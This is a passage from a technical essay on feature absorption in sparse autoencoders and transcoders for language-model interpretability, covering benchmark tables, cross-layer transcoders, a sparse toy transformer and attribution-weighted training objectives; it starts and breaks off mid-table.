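| Gemma 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 | 17.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 | 20.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 22 | 24.4 ± 22.0 | 18.8 ± 29.5 | 21.6 | 73.2 |
| Pythia 0 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 60.3 ± 16.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
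| Pythia 2 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 33.5 ± 14.8 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| Pythia 4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 40.5 ± 17.5 | 75.9 | 87.4 |
| Pythia 6 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 31.3 ± 25.7 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| Pythia 8 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 21.7 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Pythia 10 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| Llama 0 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | 4.7 ± 2.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Llama 2 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | 42.3 ± 5.1 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 27.5 | 63.3 | 81.2 |
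| Llama 6 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | 36.0 ± 14.6 | 57.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 8 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | 75.1 ± 10.3 | 63.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama 10 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | 52.3 ± 16.2 | 69.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama 12 | 9.4 ± 11.0 | 45.4 ± 18.9 | 71.1 | 77.0 |
| Llama 14 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 19.9 | 71.1 | 75.8 |

The skip transcoder has the lower score in 7 layers and the SAE in 11. If neither had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The averages over all 18 layers are also close, at 37.4 for the SAEs and 41.0 for the skip transcoders. The plain transcoders on Pythia do no better, with a lower score than the SAE in two of six layers.

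In the introduction, Paulo and colleagues claim that transcoders improve on absorption. Later they say that SAEs and transcoders behave similarly and that the results are noisy, and under future work they write that transcoders can exhibit absorption "just as much as SAEs". The tables support the later statements.

They attribute the lack of improvement to training, arguing that a transcoder only changes the SAE's objective and so cannot make training more efficient. The two-feature model suggests a simpler reason. Their SAEs read the MLP's output and reconstruct it, while their transcoders read the MLP's input and predict the same output. Both must produce the same vectors with the same number of latents, so merging parent and child has the same benefit in both.

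This also limits the comparison. To test whether predicting an activation's effect reduces absorption relative to copying the activation, one would compare a transcoder with an SAE on the MLP's input, and Paulo and colleagues did not test absorption in such SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues did compare the two, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, but only for interpretability. In a blind test of 50 latents from each, 6 transcoder latents and 16 SAE latents seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. Single-word latents are the ones that absorb first-letter features, so a dictionary with fewer of them might absorb less. But this is indirect evidence from one layer, and they did not check whether any general latent failed to fire on tokens it should cover.

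### How far to trust the scores

Paulo and colleagues do not explain the ± values, which are probably the spread between letters. A SAEBench results file on Hugging Face for a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B gives a mean absorption fraction of 0.226 with a standard deviation of 0.206. It also gives the mean number of main latents per letter as 1.1923, which is 31 divided by 26, so SAEBench probably averages over the 26 letters.

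If so, the standard error of each mean is only about a fifth of its ± value. If we also treat the letters as independent samples, the gap between the SAE and the skip transcoder exceeds two standard errors in 13 of the 18 layers, and the SAE scores lower in 10 of those 13. On these assumptions, the skip transcoders may even absorb more. But the spread between letters does not measure how much the score would change if the dictionary were retrained, and large jumps between neighbouring layers suggest that it could change a lot. Chanin's audit found that the benchmark also adds noise of its own.

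The extreme scores need careful interpretation. In Llama, the SAE scores 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7 at layer 0, but at layer 14 they score 0.1 and 52.0. An MLP's output at layer 0 depends heavily on the current token, so latents for single tokens can reconstruct most of it, and each would include its token's first letter. That could explain why the SAEs score so badly there in both Llama and Pythia. The Llama skip transcoder might do so much better because its linear path carries the first letter directly from the token's embedding. But the Pythia results don't support this, because Pythia's plain transcoder scores 54.1 at layer 0, slightly better than its skip transcoder's 60.3.

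The SAE's 0.1 at layer 14 means that nearly every letter scores close to zero. A dictionary could get this score because it has no absorption, or because its main latents write more of the first-letter direction than the activation contains. Karvonen and colleagues set the score to zero in the second case. The skip transcoder's scores have a further ambiguity because they leave out whatever the linear path writes.

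Gemma's SAEs are a poor baseline for comparing absorption because they explain only about a fifth of the variance in the MLP's output. Three of the skip transcoder's seven lower absorption scores come from Gemma. On Pythia and Llama, where the SAEs reconstruct much better, the skip transcoder has the lower score in only 4 of 14 layers.

The skip transcoders had better fidelity than the SAEs. Inserting a skip transcoder into the model raised the next-token loss by less than inserting the SAE did in 15 of the 18 layers, and by the same amount in the other three. The skip transcoders also explained more variance in every layer. As with end-to-end training, better fidelity did not reduce absorption.

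The skip transcoders' latents were also easier to interpret than those of SAEs. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to judge where the latent would fire. In the detection version of this test, the share of correct judgements rose from 70.2% for SAEs to 80.9% for skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, and from 75.8% to 79.6% on Gemma. These gains are compatible with unchanged absorption. A general latent with a few gaps loses little accuracy, because a random sample of text will rarely contain the words it misses. A latent that fires only on "short" is also very easy to explain.

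### One latent, many layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a larger kind of transcoder to study a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has latents at every layer, and each latent can write to the MLP output of its own layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents and the predicted MLP output are

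$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each latent $i$ of

$$\lambda \tanh\!\big(\kappa\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a_i\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}$ joins the latent's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector and $\kappa$ is a constant.

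The two-feature argument still holds if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are long vectors of this kind. The tanh function starts at zero and rises ever more slowly, so the penalty for representing $v_1 + v_2$ with one latent is never larger than the penalty for representing $v_1$ and $v_2$ with two. For vectors of equal length at right angles, absorption saves 59% of the parent latent's penalty under L1. With tanh, it saves 83% if $\kappa$ times the length of each vector is 1, and over 99% if that product is 3. At 3, the penalty hardly depends on how strongly a latent fires, so it is nearly a count of the active latents.

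Writing across layers may also create more ways for absorption to occur. In a single-layer transcoder, only another latent in that layer can take over the parent's contribution. In a CLT, a latent for "short" at layer 1 could write "starts with S" into the MLP outputs of layer 5 and later layers, so a general first-letter latent at layer 5 could stay inactive on that word. This is again an inference from the architecture, not a measured result.

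*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) replaces the separate limits on how many latents can fire at each layer with one limit shared across all layers. When absorption stops a latent from firing at one layer, another latent could then fire at any layer where it is more useful, so the change offers no obvious protection against absorption.

No one seems to have published an absorption score for a CLT, although other groups can now train and study CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training them, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) analyses two public ones. One covers the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B with 32,768 latents per layer, and the other the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 per layer. The first-letter task would work on either model, but a score for one layer would have to include all latents from earlier layers that write to it.

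### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the limitations of their method, under the heading of features at the wrong level of abstraction. Their example of absorption is a latent for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

Their own evidence concerns splitting. They often find latents that seem to mean "say X", because they make the model more likely to output a particular word. To test one such label, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" latent would be. But every latent fired on only some of the prompts, and latents seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. They note that a smaller CLT might therefore help but would capture less of the model's computation.

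The test shows that no latent covers the whole category, but it doesn't show why. The dictionary might have several latents for different contexts in which "during" is likely, which would be splitting. Or it might have a general latent that fails on one or two prompts because a more specific latent writes the same output there, which would be absorption. To tell these apart, one would have to check how many prompts each latent covers and what replaces it on the others.

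Some splitting is unavoidable in a transcoder, and addition provides a clear example. Before its threshold, a latent's response is a linear function of its input plus a constant. If the input is the sum of one vector for each number, the response $h$ must satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" should fire on both pairs on the left. But if both responses are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, and neither of those pairs adds up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that no latent can compute a general sum directly from the two numbers. They find latents that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and later latents that combine these into sums.

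The model's own neurons have the same limitation, so the lookup latents may well describe its computation correctly. An SAE on the MLP's output could have a single latent for "the sum is 5" if the MLP wrote one direction for it, but that latent, though more general, would not show how the MLP computed the sum.

### Grouping latents by hand

Ameisen and colleagues use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which show how the latents active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the model's answer. When latents are too specific, they combine them into groups called supernodes.

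In one of their examples, the model receives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, and completes it with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for the word in a different form or context. Ameisen and colleagues treat these latents as one unit because only the word's first letter matters for the answer and all three contribute to the same later latents. A dictionary that had absorbed "starts with D" into its latents for "digital" would produce this graph, but so would a model that looked up the first letter separately for each word, and we cannot tell from the graph alone which is the case.

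In the two-feature model, the choice of code does not matter for a single prompt if both latents are in the same group. Both codes write the same total on a child input, so the group has the same effect on later latents in either code.

The person drawing the graph still has to know which latents belong together. Ameisen and colleagues group latents that fire in similar contexts, affect the output in similar ways or have similar connections, depending on the mechanism they want to describe. They tried clustering latents automatically by decoder vectors and by connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. To check a group, they set its latents to the negative of their original activations and measure the effect on later groups. In the acronym example, suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed those for its initial.

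They acknowledge that grouping is laborious and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises, because another prompt may activate different members of the same category.

Their attribution-graph scores would not reveal absorption. The scores measure how much of the influence on the answer passes through latents rather than reconstruction errors, and a code with absorption can have the same errors as one without it. Absorption even makes the graph for a single prompt smaller, because one node replaces two.

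Interventions are more promising. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a CLT with no error on its training data may still have learned a different function from the model's. The two codes are a small example, since they predict the same output for every input in the toy data but would differ on an input with the child's direction alone, which never occurs. A researcher could create such an input by subtracting $u$ from the activation on "short". The parent-plus-child code then predicts that the MLP will stop writing $v_1$, while the absorbed code predicts that the MLP's output will not change.

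## A language model whose units are known

Korznikov and colleagues built a small language model that comes close to providing what Pythia, Llama and Gemma lack, a full list of the units the network uses. Their Sparse Transformer has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on a token:

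$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is neuron $i$'s key, the input direction it responds to. Column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is its value vector, which the neuron adds to the MLP's output $y$ when it fires. So $y$ is a sum of at most eight known vectors with known positive weights, which is the structure that SAEs and transcoders assume.

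The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to predict when the neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. For example, one neuron fires on loud noises, and another fires when a character learns a lesson.

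### The comparison at layer 2

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the MLP at layer 2. The SAE had to reconstruct the MLP's output, and the transcoder had to predict that output from the MLP's input. Each had 8,192 latents and could use eight per token, like the MLP itself.

For each neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the neuron's value vector, then averaged these best cosine similarities over all neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. By my calculation from the dimensions, a dictionary of random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower normalised reconstruction error, 0.01 compared with the SAE's 0.038.

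The transcoder did better in every other setting they tried. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training method and latents per token | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder cosine | SAE cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
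| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

This is the best evidence so far that a downstream-aware objective can bring a dictionary closer to the network's own units. The SAE had enough latents to use the true value vectors as its decoder, and the data had exactly the sparse structure that the SAE assumes. It reconstructed the output with an error of only a few per cent, but the directions it learned were mostly different from the value vectors.

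A low error did not guarantee the right units in an ordinary MLP either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes training new MLPs to imitate one of the same type from Gemma 3 4B. Reducing the new MLP's width to an eighth of the original's raised the unexplained variance from 2.3% to 15.2% and cut the share of original neurons with a close match from 72.6% to 0.9%.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its objective, because an SAE can reconstruct outputs from convenient directions that the network does not use.

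The transcoder's task is also easier because its encoder reads the MLP's input, where each neuron's key shows directly whether that neuron should fire. The SAE has to infer the active neurons from the sum of their value vectors, using a single linear layer. Suppose the value vectors pointed in random directions and the SAE's encoder compared the output with each of them. If eight neurons fired equally strongly, accidental overlap would give the best-scoring inactive neuron about two-thirds of an active neuron's score. A neuron firing half as strongly as the others would then often fall outside the top eight. A trained encoder might do better, but even with the right decoder, a linear encoder may not be able to identify the active neurons.

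The other settings do not remove this advantage, because all the transcoders still read the MLP's input through one linear layer and keep only a few latents. They closely resemble the MLP they imitate, so the gap might be smaller for an ordinary MLP, in which many neurons are active at once. But transcoders recover some units in ordinary MLPs too. In 13 public transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds latents that closely match single neurons in both encoder and decoder. These often account for around half of latent activations in later layers. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random seed, most of the latents that reappeared were ones that matched single neurons, at nearly every width they tested.

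### A high cosine can hide gaps

Korznikov and colleagues did not measure absorption in either dictionary. The average cosine does not measure it either, because it depends on what a latent adds to the output, and absorption concerns when the latent fires.

In the two-feature model, a fully absorbed parent latent writes exactly the parent's direction, so its cosine with the parent is 1 even though it never fires on a child input. If parent and child are equally long, the child latent's cosine with the child is 0.71, which noticeably lowers the pair's average. But if the child is 8.3 times as long as the parent, the ratio that fits Gemma's latent for "short", that cosine is 0.993 and the pair's average is 0.996, despite complete absorption.

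In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, latents that closely match a neuron typically fire only about a third as often as the neuron does, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A latent can therefore match a neuron closely and still miss many of its activations. Most of these misses are probably due to weak activations rather than absorption, because the strength of the neuron's activation predicts very well whether the latent fires (median AUC of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect). Absorption would also stop a latent from firing on inputs where its neuron fires strongly. However, a handful of absorbed words would barely affect the AUC.

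The paper measures "absorption" as how often the neuron closest to a latent is active when the latent fires, and notes that this differs from the definition of Chanin and colleagues. It states that absorption does not appear in its transcoders by default, but its measure includes only tokens where the latent fires, so it cannot detect tokens where the latent should fire but doesn't.

### When the network itself absorbs

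Korznikov and colleagues comment on absorption only in relation to a different experiment. They trained a dense MLP, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could fire, to imitate the sparse MLP at layer 2. Sparse neurons that often fired together relied on overlapping sets of dense neurons, and the researchers compare this overlap to absorption in SAEs.

The resemblance is loose, since sharing dense neurons does not mean that a general neuron stops firing on particular cases. The pairs they studied also need not be parent and child. They selected pairs with a pointwise mutual information above 5, meaning the two neurons fire together far more often than chance would predict. If each neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, about the average here, a pair would qualify if 15% of one neuron's firings coincided with the other's, even if the measure uses natural logarithms. In a strict hierarchy,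 all of the child's firings coincide with the parent's.

The Sparse Transformer may itself have absorbed features. It is trained to predict the next token, but it limits how many neurons can fire, and a similar limit produced absorption in the BatchTopK experiment with artificial features. The incentive to absorb may be weaker in the Sparse Transformer, because the residual stream can already carry the parent's direction from earlier layers, in which case no neuron needs to write it again.

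Some of the model's neurons are narrow. Of 20 that Korznikov and colleagues sampled at random, one fires on "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and another fires on "listen" in phrases such as "did not listen". These resemble the narrow latents for "by" in the local SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small. A dictionary that splits a word by context may therefore describe the network correctly, at least when the network is this sparse. Korznikov and colleagues do not report whether the model also has a general "listen" neuron or, if it does, whether that neuron fires on "did not listen".

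A dictionary can therefore match the network's units without having a clean parent latent, meaning one that fires on every case of the parent. The table shows the possible combinations for a general neuron and its corresponding latent.

| General neuron on child inputs | Corresponding latent on child inputs | Does the latent match the neuron? | Is it a clean parent latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | Yes | Yes |
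| Fires | Silent | No | No |
| Silent | Silent | Yes | No |
| Silent | Fires | No | Yes |

If the neuron fires and the latent doesn't, the dictionary introduced the gap, and a more faithful objective might repair it. If neither fires, a more faithful objective would preserve the gap, which suits someone tracing the MLP's computation but not someone who needs a detector.

Even if every relevant neuron has absorbed the parent, the parent may still be a feature of the network. Different neurons could write the same general direction to the residual stream for different words, and later layers could read that direction, as Gemma reads the general "starts with S" direction on "short". In that case, an SAE on the residual stream should have a clean parent latent, but a faithful transcoder for the MLP should not.

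The results for Matryoshka dictionaries are weak evidence that the two goals can conflict. These dictionaries are trained to reconstruct the activation both from their first few latents alone and from the full set, which encourages general latents. In SAEBench, their absorption worsened only slightly with width, unlike that of other SAEs. On the Sparse Transformer, however, they matched the neurons less well than any other type of dictionary compared. Their higher reconstruction error could also explain the poor match, so the match does not show that the neurons themselves have gaps.

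### A test with known parents and children

The Sparse Transformer would allow a direct test, since Korznikov and colleagues have released its weights. For each dictionary, the test could proceed as follows:

1. Record which neurons fire on held-out stories. Select pairs in which one neuron, the parent, fires almost every time the other does and also fires on many other tokens. Exclude pairs whose overlap could be due to chance.
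2. Find the latent that best predicts the parent neuron's firing on tokens where the child neuron is silent.
3. Count how often this latent fails to fire on tokens where both neurons fire.
4. On those tokens, check whether another latent writes the parent's value vector as well as the child's.

The last step doesn't need a probe, because the parent neuron's contribution is its activation times its value vector. This avoids the difficulty of scoring a transcoder with a direction learned from the residual stream.

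The two-feature model suggests that absorption saves nothing when a dictionary can use eight latents per token, because that matches the network's budget. With only four, absorption would save latents, so gaps should become more common in both the SAE and the transcoder. The existing results can't confirm this. The transcoder's average cosine fell only from 0.709 to 0.661 when its budget dropped from eight to four, but merging a parent into a much larger child would hardly change the cosine.

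This test covers only hierarchies whose parent and child have separate neurons that fire together. If the network has absorbed the parent, the general neuron won't fire on the child's inputs, so the first step will miss the pair. Finding such cases requires labels that don't come from the neurons. For example, a researcher could mark every occurrence of "listen" and look for a neuron that fires on most of them but consistently misses those in one kind of phrase.

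### Synthetic activations with known hierarchies

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds feature hierarchies into synthetic data. It generates activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which belong to 128 trees. In these trees, a child can be present only if its parent is, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength increases with its parent's. This link in strength could make absorption more complete, because a single latent can follow the changes that parent and child share.

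The benchmark uses cosine similarity to score how well latents match the features' directions, and F1 to score how well each latent's firing matches the presence of its closest feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features vary more in strength, every type of SAE recovered the directions better but had a lower F1.

They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, as is probably also the case for SAEs trained on language models. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so these features can be detected linearly with higher accuracy than the SAEs achieved. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered directions best, whereas they came last on the Sparse Transformer. One possible reason is that the synthetic features were built to form clean hierarchies,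 and the Sparse Transformer's neurons may not form them. The dictionaries also differed in relative size, since those for the Sparse Transformer had one latent per neuron.

Average F1 does not measure absorption, but the known trees would make absorption easy to isolate. One could compare how often a parent latent fires with and without a child present, at the same parent strength, and check which latent writes the parent's direction when the parent latent doesn't fire. Chanin's audit of SAEBench used the same data but left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses a specific fault instead of measuring general quality.

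Zhang's smaller synthetic test examines which latents a dictionary contains. Trained SAEs departed from the predicted switch between codes in four settings, all with 16 children per family. In those settings, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguished each child. A parent-plus-child code needs these latents, but having them does not ensure that the parent latent fires on every child.

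SynthSAEBench cannot yet test downstream-aware objectives, because it generates activations without any later computation that uses them. Adding a fixed network that takes the known features as input would make such tests possible. If that network used parent and child separately, the two-feature model predicts that training on its output would not remove absorption as long as the dictionary still had to use few latents. An attribution-based objective could be tested on the same data, where the true effect of every feature would be known.

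## Objectives that weigh latents by attribution

Both codes produce the same vector in the two-feature model, so an objective that favours the parent-plus-child code has to depend on what each latent contributes to later computation. Attribution estimates this contribution by multiplying a latent's activation by the gradient of some later quantity along the latent's decoder direction.

Chanin and colleagues suggested attribution dictionary learning as a remedy but did not say why it should work. They were more hopeful about Meta-SAEs, which break latents down further by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first.

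### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic described attribution dictionary learning as an open problem in April 2024, before the term "feature absorption" existed. The motivation is that features both represent the input and act on the output, and both roles should be sparse. On any input, only a few features should be present, and only a few should affect the output.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the language model's next-token loss with respect to the activation $a$, and let $d_i$ be latent $i$'s decoder direction. The proposed loss is

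$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|+\alpha\sum_i |f_i\,(d_i\cdot g)|+\beta\,|(a-\hat a)\cdot g|.$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE. The $\alpha$ term penalises the size of each latent's attribution. The $\beta$ term penalises the part of the reconstruction error that, to a first approximation, would change the model's loss. The extra computation is modest because the gradient for every latent can be computed from $g$ and the decoder.

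Anthropic briefly tried this loss on a one-layer transformer. The resulting latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but Anthropic did not consider the comparison conclusive and did not test for absorption.

In the two-feature model, this loss still favours absorption. Both codes reconstruct the input exactly, so the first and last terms are zero. Let $r = g\cdot u$ be the parent's effect on the model's loss and $s = g\cdot c$ the child's. On a child input, the attributions in the parent-plus-child code add up to $|r|+|s|$. The absorbed code uses one latent, which writes $u+c$, so its attribution is $|r+s|$, which is at most $|r|+|s|$ by the triangle inequality.

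The two totals are equal if parent and child push the loss in the same direction, and training then favours the absorbed code because its ordinary sparsity penalty is lower. If they push in opposite directions, the attribution penalty is also lower for the absorbed code. Suppose the parent is "bird", which makes the next word "flies" more likely, and the child is "penguin", which makes it less likely. With $r = 1$ and $s = -0.8$, the unweighted attribution penalty is 1.8 for the parent-plus-child code and 0.2 for the absorbed code. Partial absorption gives a total of $(1-\delta)|r|+|s+\delta r|$, which never rises as $\delta$ grows.

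Counting the latents with non-zero attribution would favour absorption more strongly than adding up the sizes of their attributions. If both features affect the loss, the count on a child input is 2 for the parent-plus-child code and 1 for the absorbed code, unless the merged effects cancel exactly.

### Giving parent and child separate readers

The next-token loss is a single number, so a merged latent's effects on it can cancel or add up. An objective could instead measure attributions to several later units, such as one that responds only to the parent's direction and another that responds only to the child's.

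On a child input, the parent latent in the parent-plus-child code affects the parent's reader, and the child latent affects the child's reader. In the absorbed code, the child latent affects both. Both codes have two effects of the same sizes, so they incur the same attribution penalty. A penalty on the number of effects would be higher for partial absorption, which has three effects because two latents affect the parent's reader. But it would still be the same for the parent-plus-child code and full absorption, and any remaining sparsity penalty would favour absorption.

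The result changes if the objective penalizes connections in the whole dictionary instead of effects on each input. A latent has a connection to each reader that its decoder direction reaches. If the parent has $n$ children, each with its own reader, the parent-plus-child code needs one connection per latent, or $n+1$ in total. In the absorbed code, the parent latent still needs its connection for inputs without a child, and each child latent needs two, one to the parent's reader and one to its own, for a total of $2n+1$.

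| What the penalty measures | Parent-plus-child code | Absorbed code | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to one output, on a child input | $\lvert r\rvert+\lvert s\rvert$ | $\lvert r+s\rvert$ | Absorbed code, or a tie |
| Attribution to separate readers, on a child input | $\lvert r\rvert+\lvert s\rvert$ | $\lvert r\rvert+\lvert s\rvert$ | Tie |
| Connections in the whole dictionary, with $n$ children | $n+1$ | $2n+1$ | Parent-plus-child code |

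These are calculations on the toy model, not measurements. Counting connections gives a different answer because the parent latent's connection is counted once, however many words use it, while the absorbed code repeats that connection in every child latent. A penalty on each input cannot reflect this difference, because it counts the parent feature's effect every time the feature is present, whichever latent produces it.

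### How large the connection charge must be

The connection penalty still competes with the ordinary sparsity penalty. Suppose each firing latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, each connection adds $\mu$, and a child is present on a share $p$ of inputs. Absorbing the child reduces the average sparsity penalty by $\lambda p$ and increases the connection penalty by $\mu$, so it lowers the loss whenever $p$ is above $\mu/\lambda$. If the child is present on 5% of inputs, as in the toy experiment, $\mu$ would have to exceed $\lambda/20$ to prevent absorption.

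A charge that is too high has another effect. A child latent needs at least one connection, and a rare child may not be worth that cost. If leaving out the child latent causes a squared error of $E$ on each child input, the parent-plus-child code has the lowest loss only when

$$\frac{\mu}{E-\lambda} < p < \frac{\mu}{\lambda}.$$

The dictionary drops the latents for rarer children and absorbs the parent into the latents for more common ones. With $E = 10\lambda$, the protected frequencies span only a factor of nine, while the frequencies of words vary by many orders of magnitude. Scaling the penalty by how often a latent fires would not help, because each connection would then be penalized once per firing, which brings back the tie.

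The charge is also hard to train with, because gradient descent can't minimise a count directly. An objective could add up the connections' strengths instead, but this weakens the effect. With unit-length decoder columns, a child latent that writes only its own direction has a total connection strength of 1. If it has absorbed the parent and the child is $\ell$ times as long, the total is

$$\frac{1+\ell}{\sqrt{1+\ell^2}}.$$

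This is 1.41 when parent and child are equally long, but only 1.11 when $\ell$ is 8.3, the ratio that fits Gemma's latent for "short".

None of the dictionary methods below charges for connections in this way.

### Gradients in the choice of latents

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use attribution to choose which latents fire. Their gradient SAE (g-SAE) is a TopK SAE that keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values of

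$$f_i\,\big(1+\gamma\,|d_i\cdot g|\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation before selection. The training loss is still reconstruction error, which avoids the instability and expense that they found when they put gradients in the loss.

They set $\gamma$ to 100,000 because the gradients are tiny. In their GPT-2 small dictionaries, a typical gradient along a latent's direction is about 0.000025, so the attribution part of the score is about 2.5 times as large as the activation alone.

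They chose gradients because the size of an error is a poor predictor of its effect. When they added random perturbations to GPT-2's activations, the size of a perturbation correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss. Effects varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the perturbation's direction. The gradient predicted the change better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

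Like Anthropic's $\alpha$ term, the selection rule uses attribution to a single output, but it rewards high attribution instead of penalising it. In the two-feature model with unit-length columns, the absorbed code's child latent scores $\sqrt2+\gamma|r+s|$ on a child input, while the separate latents score $1+\gamma|r|$ and $1+\gamma|s|$. If both features change the loss in the same direction, the absorbed code's child latent outranks each separate latent and takes one place instead of two, so the rule still favours absorption when places are scarce.

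If the two features' effects oppose each other, as in the "penguin" example, the merged latent may score too low to be selected, and then neither feature is reconstructed. Separate latents could still be selected. Selecting by attribution might therefore discourage absorption in the same cases where Anthropic's penalty encourages it. But the gradient depends on the actual next word, so the effects would have to oppose each other on many inputs to discourage absorption.

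Olmo and colleagues did not measure absorption. Their main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small and about 14 million tokens. At a given sparsity, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. The g-SAE latents were also better for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the output. Steering with them raised the probability of their associated tokens over five times as much as steering with TopK latents did. This isn't evidence against absorption, since a merged latent can also have a strong effect on the output.

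If anything, g-SAEs may split features more than TopK or end-to-end SAEs do. Their neighbouring decoder directions were more similar on average, by the same proxy for splitting used in the GPT-2 small study of end-to-end SAEs. Olmo and colleagues also compared 30 latents that had close neighbours with 30 that did not.

| Type of SAE | Average gradient, least similar latents | Average gradient, most similar latents |
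|---|---|---|
| g-SAE | 2.07 | 2.86 |
| TopK | 2.19 | 2.37 |
| End-to-end | 2.22 | 3.43 |

In g-SAEs and end-to-end SAEs, latents cluster in directions that strongly affect the model's loss. Olmo and colleagues suggest that these dictionaries devote more latents to influential directions, but leave open whether this makes splitting worse. Absorption could produce the same pattern, because child latents that absorbed the same influential parent would all share its direction.

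The g-SAE latents also fire less often. In a sample at 32 active latents per token, the median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end SAEs. This suggests that g-SAE latents are narrower, and it fits earlier work that found broad latents in end-to-end dictionaries. However, the end-to-end figure looks too high to be the median of a whole dictionary. With 32 active latents per token, the median can reach 1.10% only if fewer than about 5,800 latents are live, and the dictionaries in the paper's other comparisons have 15,360 latents, most of them live at this sparsity.

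### Sparse connections between two dictionaries

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to measuring attribution to separate readers. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, and penalise the connections between their latents. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the latent activations of the two SAEs, the loss is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|.$$

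The derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in each input latent would alter each output latent. At most $k^2$ entries are non-zero on one token, because only active latents contribute. This makes the method computationally practical, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

Farnik and colleagues mention absorption as a reason to want such a method, because absorption seems unlikely to be a property of the model's computation. But they do not measure absorption in their main results, and their penalty favours it in the two-feature model.

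Unlike attribution to fixed readers, the penalty uses the derivative without multiplying by the latent's activation, and its readers are themselves latents that training can merge. Suppose the MLP turns $u$ into $v_1$ and $c$ into $v_2$, with all directions orthonormal. If both SAEs have unit-length decoder columns, as theirs do, and use the encoders from the family of codes in the original proof, the Jacobian entries on a child input add up as follows.

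| Code in the input SAE | Code in the output SAE | Sum of Jacobian entries |
|---|---|---|
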